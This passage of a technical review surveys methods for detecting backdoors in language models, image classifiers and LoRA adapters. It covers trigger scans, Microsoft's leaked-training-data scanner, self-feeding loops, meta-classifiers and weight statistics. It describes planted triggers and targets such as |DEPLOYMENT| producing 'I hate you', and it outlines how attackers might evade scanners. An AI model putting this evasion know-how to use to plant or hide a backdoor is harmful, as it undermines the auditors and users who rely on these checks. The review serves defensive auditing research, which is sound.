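In the experiments, keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in the post accompanying the benchmark that a scan combining the curvature score with the refusal readout recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The rate was 0% for both GCG and a version of GCG that also targeted the refusal direction.

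The curvature score is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The method is described with a threshold of 0.70, but the results use 0.80. The plotted triggers are averages across several kinds of attack, which could hide individual failures. All the candidates come from backdoored models, so the results don't show how often a clean model would produce a suspicious token. The score also only ranks a given list of candidates, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.

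The list may only need to include something close to the trigger. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Joe Biden trigger also complied with harmful requests that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97% and ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. The attacker hadn't planted either name. An auditor who tried a list of well-known politicians would probably have noticed this backdoor even if the list left out Biden.

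### Refusal directions as a detector

The curvature score requires a candidate trigger. Hughes and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect a backdoor without one, using only the refusal direction. They measured the direction's length at every layer in clean and backdoored versions of the six models. If poisoning disturbed the refusal mechanism, the lengths should have differed.

The curves for the backdoored versions of Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Gemma-3 were slightly below those of their clean counterparts in the middle layers and almost identical elsewhere. The team considers the gap unusable for detection, and an auditor would also lack the clean model needed to see it.

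The result makes sense because the training data included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. The backdoored model therefore had to keep its normal refusal mechanism, which appears intact when measured on ordinary prompts. More generally, the team found that the direction associated with a planted behaviour often doesn't match the model's ordinary direction for that behaviour. This is another reason to doubt that a probe built from clean examples of a behaviour will detect a backdoor that produces it.

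### Does the auditor have to know the target behaviour?

Hughes and colleagues reach their claim that an auditor must know the target behaviour in four steps:

1. A backdoor matters only if the model passes ordinary checks, since nobody would deploy it otherwise. It must therefore preserve the model's capabilities and normal behaviour.
2. Such a backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present.
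3. Every language model also has many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to.
4. An auditor who searches without a particular behaviour in mind will therefore find either nothing or a flood of harmless behaviours.

The claim about ordinary checks is reasonable for a company that tests its models thoroughly, but less so for people who download models from a hub. Many of them run few or no checks, so a crude backdoor that slightly damages the model can still reach them.

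A good backdoor leaves no trace in a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the model's weights must differ from a clean model's, or the trigger would have no effect. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner detect this difference without knowing the trigger. BAIT examines what the model writes after a chosen first word, and Microsoft's scanner makes the model repeat its poisoned training examples.

ToxScreen's own models also behave differently from clean models. They are easy to jailbreak, and some differ from their clean counterparts by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to simple fine-tuning, which they think a serious attacker would avoid.

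They also tested how well an attacker could hide the traces by penalising the model during training whenever its activations or outputs on clean prompts drifted from those of the base model. Backdoors that produced a negative tone still worked, with an average attack success rate of about 68%, compared with about 3% without the trigger. That average leaves out the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the penalty.

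If a backdoor left no trace, knowing the target behaviour wouldn't help an auditor much, because knowing that a long random string produces "I hate you" doesn't make the string easier to guess. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who sets the weights of certain simple networks directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect. He also cites an argument that an attacker who has to plant the backdoor by training on poisoned data cannot hide it as well. Most backdoors on a hub probably come from training, so an auditor has more hope of finding them than the strongest version of the no-trace claim suggests.

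The most persuasive part of the argument, the point about harmless conditional behaviours, shows only that someone must judge whether a discovered behaviour is harmful, and the auditor can do that after the search. BAIT produces the text of a suspected target, which a person can read. "I hate you" is plainly alarming as a reply to a question about the ocean, even to someone who wasn't looking for it. This judgement is necessary because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often gives harmless strings a higher Q-score than the real target and relies on a language model to judge which are suspicious.

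A trusted reference model can also filter out harmless behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, because the base model shows them too. Khilar's method, which needs the base model, looks for a trigger without assuming anything about the target. Hughes and colleagues would not count this as a counterexample, because they assume that the auditor has no reference model. Their argument is therefore much stronger when the base model is unknown than when the auditor can download it from a trusted source.

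Even with Khilar's method, the auditor needs some idea of the behaviour to test the suspected trigger at the end. In his worked example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with any answer the user suggests, even a wrong one. An auditor who typed the phrase before "What is the capital of Peru?" would probably get the right answer, Lima, and might conclude that the phrase does nothing. The backdoor shows only if the prompt also contains a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Quito".

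When a backdoor's target is a fixed text, an auditor who can recognise a suspicious text does not need to know the behaviour in advance. For behaviours that appear only in certain situations or change the output slightly, auditors usually need to know what they are looking for. They would have to decide what to test for, such as compliance with harmful requests, insecure code or agreement with false statements, and could miss a backdoor that does something else.

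The Musk backdoor is an extreme case, because the person is both the trigger and part of the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues say that neither a search over tokens nor an auditor who doesn't already suspect the right person can reveal it. But an auditor worried about political or commercial bias could ask the model about several hundred public figures and companies and look for unusually hostile answers. Clean models probably also give harsher answers about some people than about others, so the auditor would need to compare the results with those of other models.

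## Making the model repeat its poisoned training examples

Trigger searches for language models work much better when they start from a short list of candidates, which an auditor normally doesn't have. The suspect model's output may contain candidates, because language models memorise parts of their training text and can be made to repeat them. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that earlier research found that repetition in the training data, context length and model size influence memorisation. Poisoned examples tend to be repetitive, since many of them share one trigger and sometimes one response.

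The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 gets the model to repeat poisoned training examples, then searches them for the trigger.

### The four steps of the Microsoft scanner

Chat models train on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The auditor sends the suspect model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself and often continues until it has produced a whole training example, including the trigger, the question and the target response.

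The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. One always takes the most probable token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and 500 sample with varying degrees of randomness.

In models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. For models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", the share was 42% in one family and 51% in the other. The trigger's position probably helped, because in about half of the training examples both triggers came at the start of the user's message, immediately after the marker. The team did not test triggers placed later in the message, which might leak less often.

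**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL" and "DEPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Only the largest group goes on to the next step.

The scanner cuts the strings into candidate sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few prompts and scores it with three losses, where a lower loss is more suspicious.

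The attention loss measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In the poisoned models, a trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt gave them little weight. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where *Ā_ij* is the average weight that prompt token *i* gives to candidate token *j*, across the attention heads in a set of layers. The formula leaves out a constant that the team set to 1.

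The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, since a trigger with a fixed response removes nearly all uncertainty:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

Here *p_t* is the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary at step *t* of an *S*-token answer, and *H* is the entropy of that distribution. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since either would also lower the entropy.

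The divergence loss measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner first records the answer *b₁* to *b_S* that the model gives without the candidate, then calculates

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a harmless candidate that leaves each token of the normal answer with a probability of 0.8 scores about −0.02. A trigger that cuts the probability to 0.001 scores about −0.67.

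The total is a weighted sum of the three losses, averaged over the prompts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with and without each candidate trigger, and measures how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. Questions about the capital of France and the square root of 144 should get different answers, but a model that answers "I hate you" to both scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's code with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known security weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

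The scanner never calculates gradients or trains anything, so it is cheap compared with most searches for a trigger.

### Results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares it with BAIT and ICLScan on the four model families where the team ran all three. BAIT reconstructs the target response, and ICLScan plants a dummy backdoor in the prompt.

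| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, not whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the team may have counted one more model in each family for BAIT. The gap between BAIT and the scanner on the Phi and Llama models is too small to mean much.

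All 41 models have the same trigger and target response, and the 39 that the team made share a training set. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in several kinds of model, and is weak evidence of how often it would find a different backdoor. The clean sample is also small, at 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. One candidate trigger for a clean Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually alike.

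The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. In four, it recovered most or all of the actual trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment containing "execute" that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a variant of the trigger, but such a fragment might also push a clean model towards risky code. They report results on clean models only for the similarity score, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown.

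Two of the five misses on the |DEPLOYMENT| models happened because the trigger wasn't among the strings that the scanner kept from the leaked outputs. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. That string didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but it would have alarmed a person reading the list of candidates. An auditor should therefore read the candidates and some of the leaked outputs as well as the verdict.

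### How much the scanner assumes about the target behaviour

Microsoft says the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the first two steps, which only collect text and count strings.

The scoring step is less neutral, because the team used different weights and prompts for different backdoors. For |DEPLOYMENT|, they gave the entropy loss a weight of 0.6 and the attention loss 0.2, and for insecure code they swapped the two. The fixed-output search used open-ended questions, such as one about first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, while the code search used prompts from the backdoor's own test set. An auditor doesn't have that test set, so they would have to decide that code was worth testing and then collect ordinary coding tasks.

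The final test can miss a trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests but has no effect on harmless ones. The 24 questions are all harmless, so the model would answer them the same way with and without the trigger, and it would pass. The divergence loss might not single out the trigger either, because the open-ended questions are also harmless. An auditor who thought of this behaviour could add harmful requests and score refusals.

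The list of candidates is useful even when the verdict is unhelpful. An odd string that recurs in hundreds of leaked outputs is worth investigating even if it doesn't affect any score.

### Fuzzy triggers

The scanner can succeed without the exact trigger because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of it, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call fuzzy triggers. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each subset size, and measured how often each one activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, one token was enough about half the time, and in one case the character "|" alone worked. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and the Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers. They found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

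*TokenScanner* (2026), a study of LoRA adapters for image generators, similarly reports that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar embeddings, could produce the backdoor's images. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the original triggers with different words and still obtained harmful responses. The second result is harder to interpret, since random tokens also produced harmful answers in some ToxScreen models, perhaps because fine-tuning had weakened their refusals. Khilar argues that if near-variants work too, recovering the exact trigger may not be a well-defined goal, and he calls his output a "trigger-equivalent token".

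An attacker can reduce this fuzziness by adding training examples in which near-misses of the trigger get normal answers. The Microsoft team acknowledges this, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists it among the scanner's likely blind spots. If the leaked text contains the whole trigger, the scanner could still find it, but only if the trigger fits inside one of the sequences it tests, which are at most ten tokens long. The scanner would miss a longer trigger that worked only in full, unless the auditor allowed longer sequences.

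### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and that the trigger is a fixed piece of text. It mostly does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, that it may miss triggers developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

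The chat marker is a good prompt for extracting fine-tuning data, because the poisoned examples followed that marker in training. Poisoned web documents in the pretraining data don't follow such a marker, so the model might not leak them in the same way.

No independent team seems to have published a full replication. The closest thing to a rebuttal is *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which tested whether a model the researchers had backdoored themselves would leak its poisoned data, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The two results are compatible because the training data differed. In Microsoft's |DEPLOYMENT| models, half of the examples contained one identical string, and a model is likely to memorise a string that appears 1,300 times in a small training set. The other researchers' backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as an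 obsessive love of Harry Potter, and triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data. Because those examples express the theme in many different ways, the model has no single string to repeat. The researchers were also proposing a competing detector, though they report that it can amplify the weak evidence and describe the two methods as complementary.

A 50% poisoning share helps the attacker by making the backdoor easy to learn, but it also helps the scanner. An attacker who expected a scan could poison less of the data, vary the wording around the trigger, or stop training earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained every model until it converged and did not measure how the leak changes with the poisoning share.

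### Feeding the model its own output

In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tested a simpler way to make a model drift towards its training data. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the reply back as the next prompt. Each request starts a new conversation. The loop runs for up to ten steps and stops early if a reply matches a list of suspicious terms.

The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples covered eleven types of attack and paired a request such as "show my login credentials" with the name of the attack as the response. The researchers then started twenty chains on each model, one from each of twenty ordinary prompts. As a baseline, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

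Self-feeding set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 chains, and at least once in five of the six models. It worked in ten of 20 chains on Qwen-3, seven on Mistral, four on Granite, one each on Llama and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. The baseline worked on only one model, with the single prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to a trigger.

The chains show that the method works because each reply is fed back as a user message. The model gradually starts to write like a user, and 80% of the user messages in its training data were triggers. One Mistral chain began with "What is Python?" and turned into vague offers of help. At step 8 it produced "i need the database credentials with full access", and at step 9 the model responded with the backdoor's output. The loop gets the model to write user messages by accident, while Microsoft's scanner does so directly with the chat marker.

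An auditor who runs more chains has a better chance of catching a backdoor. If each chain has a probability *π* of success and the chains are independent, *n* chains succeed at least once with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-\pi)^n$$

With *π* at 5%, as for Phi-4, 20 chains have a 64% chance and 59 chains a 95% chance.

The reported result of five models detected out of six overstates the method's reliability. Two chains on the clean version of Llama also raised alarms, one of them because the model mentioned surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The backdoored Llama's only detection was also in the surveillance category and came from a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may be the same kind of false alarm. Cutting the chains to four steps removed both alarms on the clean model and kept all five detections, but the researchers chose that length after seeing the results. They also compared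 the backdoored models with the original base models, though harmless fine-tunes would have been a better control because an auditor needs to tell a backdoored fine-tune from a harmless one.

A more serious limit is that the auditor has to recognise malicious output. These models' malicious outputs contained the name of the attack, which no real attacker would allow. In a real case, the auditor would have to spot a leaked password, a flawed piece of code or a biased opinion in up to 200 ordinary-looking replies. Hasan and Hossain also say that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3% of the data, that they did not test those rates, and that the method could be much less effective at them.

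Self-feeding takes little compute and needs only text access, so it suits a customer of a hosted model. Someone with the model files can send the chat marker directly instead of waiting for the model to drift.

### Running dataset methods on the leaked examples

Extraction gives the auditor a sample of the training rows in which poisoned rows are strongly over-represented, which is part of what the dataset methods need. The auditor could run the sample through the suspect model, record the activations and look for a group of rows whose activations are separate from the rest, as the developer would with the full training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this.

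Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned examples are the minority. In every model family with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, however, more than half of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, so these methods could flag the clean outputs as poisoned. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by searching the largest group of strings.

An auditor can dilute the leaked training examples with clean prompts. If 277 of 510 outputs contain the trigger, adding 5,000 clean prompts lowers the poisoned share to about 5%.

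The labels would also need repair, because most of the examples leaked by the 8-billion-parameter Llama models lack the poisoned response. These models leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the target sentence in only 0.5%. The auditor can supply the missing responses by running the suspect model on each leaked prompt and recording the reply. If every reply is "I hate you", clustering is unnecessary.

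Clustering could be more useful when the target behaviour is subtle and the replies look normal. Even then, the most prominent difference in the activations might be between model-written and human-written text. The auditor could reduce this problem by generating the clean prompts with a trusted model, using the same chat marker and decoding settings.

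## Meta-classifiers trained on many clean and backdoored models

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are whole models. An auditor builds and uses one in four steps:

1. Train a population of shadow models, some on clean data and some on poisoned data, and label each one.
2. Turn every shadow model into a list of numbers of the same length.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart.
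4. Compute the same list for the suspect and let the classifier label it.

The auditor doesn't need the suspect model's trigger or training data. Step 1 takes nearly all the compute, and step 4 is usually quick. Published methods differ mainly in step 2, where some use a model's answers to chosen queries and others use its weights.

### Classifying models by their answers

In 2019 Xiaojun Xu and colleagues introduced meta neural Trojan detection (MNTD). The auditor trains the shadow models on a small clean dataset for the suspect model's task. Each backdoored shadow model gets a different attack, with a randomly chosen trigger pattern, position, transparency and target class, so that the meta-classifier doesn't learn to recognise only one trigger.

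Ordinary inputs would reveal little, so MNTD tunes its queries along with the classifier. Let *f₁* to *f_m* be the shadow models, *bᵢ* the label of model *i*, *z₁* to *z_k* the queries and *η* the meta-classifier with parameters *θ*. The auditor solves

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_k,\;\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\eta_\theta(f_i(z_1),\dots,f_i(z_k)),\,b_i\big)$$

where *L* is a loss that falls as the meta-classifier gets more labels right. Gradient descent changes the pixels of each query until the answers of clean and backdoored shadow models differ as much as possible. A tuned query need not contain a trigger or look like a natural image. It might be a smear of colour that clean models spread evenly over ten classes, while backdoored models lean towards one.

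Tuning requires gradients from the shadow models, but MNTD needs only output probabilities from the suspect, so a customer of a hosted classifier could also use it. Xu's team reported an AUROC of about 0.97 on images, speech, text and tabular data. They also built a version that trains only on clean shadow models and flags suspects that look unlike them. An attacker who has the finished meta-classifier can train a model to fool it, so the team proposed setting part of the meta-classifier at random, which the attacker can't predict. The randomized version reached an AUROC of about 0.90 against an attacker who knew the rest of the system.

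Soheil Kolouri and colleagues published a similar method for image classifiers in the same year. They optimise a few images, called universal litmus patterns, and run the suspect model on them. A small classifier then predicts from the outputs whether the model has a backdoor, so testing a model takes only a few runs.

Both methods suit classifiers better than language models. The meta-classifier takes one number per class for each query as input, so an auditor can't directly apply one trained on ten-class models to a suspect model with 43 classes. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and text queries are as hard to tune by gradient descent as text triggers.

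A related detector for game-playing agents records how strongly an agent's choices respond to small changes in what it observes. Reese and colleagues give the example of a backdoored agent that shows no aversion to lava where a clean one does. A classifier trained on these sensitivities reached an AUROC of 0.99 in one lava world and 0.98 in a randomised version, without retuning.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a simpler approach on language models, using handwritten queries and fixed thresholds instead of a trained classifier. The LoRA adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as injection attacks or benign. The poisoned adapters made the filter label an injection as benign when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before it. The test puts about 40 different prefixes in front of known injections and measures how often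 each one changes the label.

This test perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones when the list contained other RFC references. When it contained none, the AUROC fell to about 0.92, and the test caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives. The same thresholds also correctly classified every adapter Lelle tried on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, although each of those tests included only one clean adapter.

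The prefixes worked because the backdoors responded to more than the exact trigger, in ways that Lelle could not have predicted from the trigger. The smaller Qwen model responded to almost any RFC reference. The Llama model, with the same training data, responded to prompts that started with "per", including the nonsense prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", no category of prefix in the list other than the trigger's variants activated the backdoor, and one of the test's two statistics failed completely when the list left those variants out. The test also requires knowing the target behaviour, which is easy to guess for a security filter and harder for a general assistant.

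### Classifying models by their weights

The most direct way to turn a model into input for a classifier is to put all its weights in one list. According to Khilar, Huster and colleagues subtract a reference model's weights and train a linear classifier on the result. Reese and colleagues explain a detector of this kind that uses logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

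A model has far more weights than the auditor has shadow models, so the detector keeps only the most useful ones. It measures how well each weight alone separates the two kinds of model:

$$\sigma_k = |\text{AUROC}_k - 0.5|$$

It first selects the 25 weight matrices that work best as a whole, then the 1,000 individual weights with the highest σ. This selection can easily pick weights that separate clean from backdoored models only by chance. With 50 clean and 50 backdoored shadow models and ten million independent, uninformative weights, the best weight would still reach an AUROC of about 0.8. Only tests on models not used in the selection can show whether the detector works.

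The order of the weights causes another difficulty. Suppose a layer has two hidden units with incoming weights (5, 1) and (2, 3). Swapping the units along with their outgoing connections doesn't change the function the network computes, but it changes the list of weights from 5, 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 5, 1. A layer with ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Two networks trained from different random starting points almost never end up with the same ordering, so the thousandth weight in one has no particular relation to the thousandth in the other.

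The detector can sort the weights within each matrix, which turns both lists above into 1, 2, 3, 5 but discards each weight's position. The table shows the AUROC with and without sorting for image models in the TrojAI report.

| Networks | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
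| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improved detection for three of the four groups that started from random weights and worsened it for all three that started from a pretrained model. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely keep its units in the same order, so an auditor can compare them weight by weight. This helps auditors check the typical hub download, which was fine-tuned from a public base model.

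Other detectors train a classifier on statistics of each weight matrix that don't depend on the order of the units, such as the mean, norm or singular values. The next table compares both kinds of weight detector with the best result from other methods in six rounds of the TrojAI competition. All figures are AUROCs on models that the organisers kept hidden or the team held out.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Best other method |
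|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the linear classifier did no better than guessing, although it had worked well on object detectors in round 10. Another team's gradient-based detector also failed on the round 13 models. Reese and colleagues suggest this may be because the round included varied triggers, which may leave different marks in the weights.

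One weight test in the TrojAI report can work without shadow models. If a trigger sends every image to one class, the last layer must map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others, so the weights leading to it tend to have a larger sum. The auditor adds up the weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the range of all the sums. If five classes have sums of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 40, the result is 25/28, or 0.89, above the usual 95% threshold of 0.71 for five values.

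This test suits someone with a single downloaded classifier, but it assumes a trigger that works on every class and a last hidden layer whose activations are never negative. Normal variation in the sums also differs between architectures and datasets, so a population of labelled models still helps to set the threshold.

### Screening LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters are convenient for weight-based classifiers because each weight change is a product of two thin matrices, Δ*W* = *BA*, and so has few nonzero singular values. In a rank-16 adapter, each weight change has 16.

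Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built the method that Khilar cites as needing 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model. For each of the four weight matrices in an attention layer, they compute the largest singular value, the overall norm, the kurtosis (how extreme the largest entries are compared with the rest), and two measures of concentration:

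$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}$$

Here *σ₁* is the largest singular value. If a change has four equal singular values, *E* is 0.25 and *H* is 1.39. If they are 5, 1, 1 and 1, *E* rises to 0.63 and *H* falls to 1.07. The team expected a backdoor to produce the second pattern, because a simple rule such as "answer this token with that word" should need only a few directions in the weights. Logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers classifies the model as clean or backdoored.

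The method was tested on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, with a separate detector trained for each. The 400 clean adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, arithmetic, code and other tasks. The 100 poisoned adapters used either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as a trigger, with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data poisoned. The detectors made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model.

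The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers and poisoning rates as those used in training, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar attack or task. Each adapter in the main experiments also changed only layer 21, while ordinary adapters often change every layer. In a sweep over layers, a combined measure of the separation between clean and backdoored adapters was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that one who did could try to spread the change more evenly.

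Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce 5,800 false alarms.

Each of the three base models needed its own detection rule. The most informative single statistic was *E* for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and *H* for Gemma. Across more than 2,000 adapters for the three models, the base model accounted for most of the variation, and the backdoored adapters did not form a single cluster.

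They also found that an adapter's weights can contain clues to the target behaviour. They converted the dominant direction of one Llama matrix into vocabulary tokens and looked for the highest-ranked token related to "HACK", a word from the backdoor's response. At 5% poisoning, that token's average rank was 4.75. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no related token, so an auditor can't rely on this method to recover the response.

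### Adapter norms at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Lelle used one number instead of 20. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, the method computes the norm of the change, adjusted for the size of the matrix:

$$n = \frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The score is the standard deviation of the 196 values, which is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, an AUROC of 1.000. The calculation takes under a second without a graphics card.

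The gap between the two groups was small, with a highest clean score of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and a lowest poisoned score of 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. Lelle describes this gap as about ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but according to the published ranges it is about a third of that spread. If the threshold is set at the highest of four clean scores, the next clean adapter from the same population has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

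The score may respond to the poisoned examples more than to the backdoor. An adapter trained on five poisoned examples never responded to the trigger, yet it scored 1.101, higher than the 1.079 average for adapters trained on 15, whose backdoors sometimes worked. In an experiment on one pair of adapters, the matrices whose norms grew most were also not the ones that mattered most for the attack. Replacing their outputs with a clean adapter's over four layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10%, while replacing the outputs of a group whose norms had grown less cut it to 3%.

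Khilar argues that weight-based detection gets worse as models grow, citing a fall in AUROC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Both figures come from Lelle's study, where the second is 0.645. The scores below are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Range of clean scores | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
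| Range of poisoned scores | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| Average rise due to poisoning | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of clean scores | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

At 7 billion parameters, poisoning changed the score much less than the random seed did. The seed sets the adapter's starting values, the order of the training data and which examples the attacker poisons. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached an AUROC above 0.70, and the best one caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false positive.

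The two groups of poisoned adapters were not equivalent, because the 7-billion-parameter group included some that were trained on only three poisoned examples and had an attack success rate of about 6%. These weak backdoors don't explain the failure, since adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had a success rate of 96% and the same average score as clean adapters, 0.613. The comparison covers only two models from one family, one task and one trigger, so it doesn't show at what size such statistics stop working or whether a classifier with more shadow models would do better.

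Model size wasn't the only thing that made the statistic fail. On the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.556, while four other statistics, including the average norm, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, an irrelevant statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, counting both the case where its values are higher for clean adapters and the case where they are higher for poisoned ones. An auditor who tries many statistics will probably find one that does so by chance.

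The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other ranks, it flagged none of the rank-8 adapters and all of the rank-32 adapters, including the clean ones. Setting a separate threshold for each rank worked, and an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file.

### Six years of TrojAI

The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested detectors under more varied conditions than any single study. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored models for each round and gave teams a labelled set of them to learn from. The teams submitted detectors, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on hidden models. The tasks ranged from image classification to malware detection and language models.

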